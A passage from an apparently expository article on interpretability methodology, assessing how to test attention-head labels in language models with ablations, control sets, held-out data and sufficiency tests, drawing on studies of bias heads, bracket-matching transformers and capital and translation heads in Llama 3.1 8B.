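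Quirke then moved that head's output from a problem about adding times into one about subtracting them, which raised the log-probability of the first problem's answer by 1.209 nats. The increase was 1.338 nats when both problems required the same operation. The head evidently carried over something general about the prompt, so the first increase does not show that it carried an instruction to add.

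None of the tested heads met all of Quirke's criteria. But the full transfer test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type, and its positive controls don't prove that the test would have detected a real instruction in these heads.

A head labelled "country to capital" could fail this transfer test even if its label is correct. Quirke was looking for heads that carry information about which operation to perform, whereas this label describes a head that performs the operation. The output of such a head should carry the answer, so moving it from a prompt about Egypt to a prompt about France should push the model towards "Cairo".

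### A correlation of −0.950 that suggested the wrong cause

Some researchers try to make models fairer by finding "bias heads" and removing them. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) audited one such method on Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models were asked, for example, whether men or women are more trustworthy. An answer counted as unfair if it chose a group, and as fair if it declined or hedged.

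The method maps which heads are more active in unfair answers than in fair ones, measuring activity by how strongly each head writes in a reference direction taken from the response. Alam made a second map by comparing long answers with short ones, ignoring fairness. The two maps had a correlation of −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama, so heads that were more active in unfair answers tended to be less active in long ones. This result and four further checks suggested that the method had found heads that respond to length.

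But longer answers also tended to be fairer in all of these data, because choosing a group takes few words and declining takes many. To separate length from fairness, Alam kept the same ten heads and gave Qwen the same 60 questions with two new prompts, one asking for a short answer and the other for a detailed one. The table shows how the heads' score correlated with length and unfairness under each prompt.

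| Prompt | Correlation with length | Correlation with unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | −0.679 | 0.780 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.224 | 0.615 |
| Detailed answer | −0.277 | 0.387 |
| Short answer | −0.025 | 0.725 |

With the short-answer prompt, length explained only 1% of the variation in the score. Alam calls this decisive, but the short answers averaged ten tokens and varied little in length, so an effect of length would have been hard to detect. For direct answers, the correlation between length and the score remained strong. Better evidence against length as the explanation is that its correlation with the score changes sign between prompts, while the correlation between unfairness and the score is always positive. Across all four prompts, the choice of prompt explained 64% of the variation in the score and length explained 43%.

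Even with length ruled out, the score could be responding to the names of the groups rather than to bias. In 59 of the 60 short answers, the label was "unfair" if the answer named one of the groups and "fair" if it didn't, so these data can't separate the two explanations.

Removing the bias heads did not make the models fairer either. In Alam's test on 80 new questions, no removal with usable results reduced the share of unfair answers. Removing one set of heads in Llama appeared to reduce that share by 12.7 percentage points, but 31% of the resulting answers were neither fair nor unfair, so Alam attributed the drop to damage to the model and excluded the result.

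Removing the opposite set, heads that scored high for fair answers but not for unfair ones, turned 8 of Qwen's refusals and 13 of Llama's into unfair answers and changed no answer in the other direction. The experiment could therefore detect the effect of removing ten heads, which makes the failure of the bias heads more informative. However, removing a second set of bias heads, which Alam chose under another reading of the method's description, also eliminated 8 of Qwen's refusals. The method may be finding heads involved in refusal on both sides of its comparison.

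Alam's scores come from activations, so the lesson applies to MAPS only by analogy. MAPS computes its static scores without prompts or answers, but its lists of pairs can also mix two properties. For example, the capital is the largest city in most countries, so a head that promotes each country's largest city would score well as a capital head. Countries such as Turkey, where Ankara is the capital and Istanbul is the largest city, would distinguish the two labels.

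### Prediction without causation

A pattern inside a model can also predict behaviour well without helping to produce it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to judge strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. The first counts a string as valid if it has as many opening as closing brackets, and the second also requires the brackets to be properly nested. The string ")(" is valid only under the first rule. All the models did almost perfectly on strings like those in training, but different models followed different rules on strings where the two conflicted.

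In some models, heads attended differently to positions where closing brackets had outnumbered opening ones. These models were more likely to follow the nesting rule. Li and colleagues could therefore use attention on familiar strings to predict how a model would treat unfamiliar ones.

The researchers then forced the heads to attend equally to all earlier tokens. Models in which these heads consistently favoured the violations became worse at applying the nesting rule, as expected. But models with another, much more common type of head became better at it, which means those heads had been interfering with the rule even though they predicted it. The result was similar when they changed one head at a time.

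This experiment compared models, while MAPS compares heads within a model, but it still shows that a score may be useful for forecasting even if it fails a removal test. It also shows how much removal tests depend on the data. The intervention barely affected accuracy on familiar strings, and its effects on familiar and unfamiliar strings had a correlation of only 0.24. Finding that a head can be removed without harm on one kind of prompt is therefore weak evidence that the head never matters.

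### Several explanations can pass the same test

Even when a label passes causal tests, other labels may pass them too. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks to compute simple logical functions, keeping them small enough that the researchers could list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, several interpretations of one circuit and several algorithms that matched the same network under causal tests. These networks had no attention heads, so the result doesn't show how often a head in a language model has several equally good labels.

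Probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of networks with random weights, a related problem that some of the same researchers discuss in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found apparent signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper recommends testing each finding against explicit alternatives and quantifying the uncertainty.

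For a head labeled "country to capital", one alternative is the scrambled head described earlier, which reads from and writes into the same spaces but connects them at random. Another is a rival label, such as "country to largest city". A high score or a drop in accuracy supports the original label only to the extent that these alternatives predict a different result.

### Two results from Llama 3.1 8B

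The MAPS results for country to capital and English to Spanish are similar on the first level of the ranking. Static and dynamic scores correlate at 0.85 for capitals and 0.82 for Spanish in the restricted condition, and both figures hardly change with free attention. But these correlations did not predict how differently removing the heads would affect the two tasks. When Elhelo and Geva removed them, Llama lost three quarters of its correct capitals but none of its ability to translate.

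As a group, the 19 heads removed for capitals reach the third level. They arguably reach the fourth too, because average accuracy on the control tasks did not change. That conclusion is provisional because the test reused countries, did not match layers and used favourable control tasks. There is no direct evidence for the fifth level. Only 5 of the 19 heads have the label, and removing the group can't show what each head does with a country's name.

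The Spanish heads remain at the first two levels. Their result contradicts the claim that Llama needs them to translate single words after three examples, but not the claim that they write Spanish words when they attend to English ones.

### A test plan for a label read from weights

A better test would combine six requirements. The table shows how they apply to the capital heads of Llama 3.1 8B and which results would count against the label.

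| Requirement | How to meet it | Evidence against the label |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs | Choose the heads with 36 countries and test on the other 9, rotating until each country has had its turn | Damage only for countries used in the choice |
| Layer-matched controls | Remove equally large sets of other heads from the same layers | Many of these sets do as much damage |
| Continuous measure | Record the log-probability of the right capital for every country | A change no larger than with the control sets |
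| Control tasks fixed in advance | Ask for the same countries' languages, currencies and largest cities | Equal damage to these answers |
| Sufficiency test | Keep only each head's push towards the capital of the country it attends to | The model loses the answer anyway |
| Prediction for new prompts | State the expected effect on differently worded questions before running them | The effect occurs only with the original wording |

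The first run should remove only the five labelled heads. A second run could also remove the other 14 to show how much the low-scoring heads contribute. If only the second run does damage, the 15% threshold has selected the wrong heads or too few of them.

The number of control sets limits how strong the evidence can be. If k of B control sets do at least as much damage as the selected heads, Huang calculates

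p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

The five random draws in MAPS therefore can't give a p-value below 0.17. A test needs at least 19 random sets to reach 0.05 and 999 to reach 0.001. Each set needs its own run because the effects of single heads may not sum to the effect of the whole set. Running 999 sets on 45 short prompts takes about 45,000 predictions, a modest amount of compute for a model of this size.

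Recording more than one continuous measure also helps. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, removed a group of heads from Pythia 1B and compared the damage with that from removing five random groups. The increase in loss was 1.95 standard deviations above the random average, while the drop in the right token's score was 52.5 standard deviations above it. The model may have made up for much of the lost score elsewhere. Standard deviations from only five groups are very unreliable, which is another reason to use more controls.

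The sufficiency test could follow the one that McDougall and colleagues ran on head 10.7 in GPT-2 small. When a head attends to "France", the test would keep only the part of its output that promotes "Paris", so a head that promotes all capitals after every country would lose most of its output.

Null results need two extra checks. The first is to confirm that the intervention took place. Alam checked that the model's next-token probabilities had changed, after an earlier run in which the code that removed the heads had silently stopped working and the results looked just like a genuine null. The second is a positive control, which Alam had in the opposite set. For Spanish, this could be a group of heads whose removal is already known to damage translation. If removing that group has an effect in the same experiment and removing the MAPS heads doesn't, the null is much more convincing.

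### Standards for different uses

How much of this evidence someone needs depends on how they will use the label. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues separate methods for locating the parts of a model behind a behaviour from methods for changing that behaviour. A mistake in locating those parts is usually less serious than a mistake in changing the behaviour.

Someone looking for candidate heads can accept fairly weak evidence, because a false positive only wastes a removal test. Static scores are most useful for this kind of search. For capitals in Llama 3.1 8B, they narrowed the search to 2% of the heads, and those heads turned out to matter a great deal. Scoring another relation also takes little work once the researcher has the weights. Missed heads are a bigger problem than false positives, because nobody tests them. A researcher can estimate how many were missed by also removing some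 groups of heads that scored zero.

Xu tested another low-compute method for finding candidates, which groups heads whose attention tends to be sharply focused on the same inputs. In two ordinary models, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, removing the proposed groups did more damage than removing random ones, both on synthetic sequences and on natural text. The OLMo result on synthetic sequences is weak evidence because the model got only 1% of those examples right before any heads were removed.

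The method failed in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward networks. The method's groups matched known types of head about three standard deviations better than chance, but removing the proposed group improved the model's predictions. Xu concludes that researchers can use a signal that takes little compute to propose a group of heads, but must confirm the group by ablation. The same two steps would suit MAPS.

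Anyone who edits a model has to show that the edit works on the kinds of prompt people will use and that the model's other abilities survive. In Alam's excluded result from Llama, for example, anyone who looked only at the share of unfair answers would have mistaken a damaged model for a fairer one. If these tests are thorough, the edit can be acceptable even if the head's label is wrong, though a wrong label makes side effects harder to anticipate.

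Certifying that a model lacks a behaviour takes the most evidence, and static scores are least suited to it. After Elhelo and Geva removed the Spanish heads from Llama 3.1 8B, a scan of the remaining heads would have found nothing, but it would have been wrong to certify on that basis that the model lacked the behaviour, because it still translated 33 of 34 words correctly.

A certifier would have to test behaviour directly, including on prompts designed to bring it out. Even then, the tests would only give an upper limit on how often the behaviour occurs. If it never appears in 3,000 randomly drawn prompts, its rate on prompts of that kind is probably below 0.1%, but it could be much higher on other kinds.
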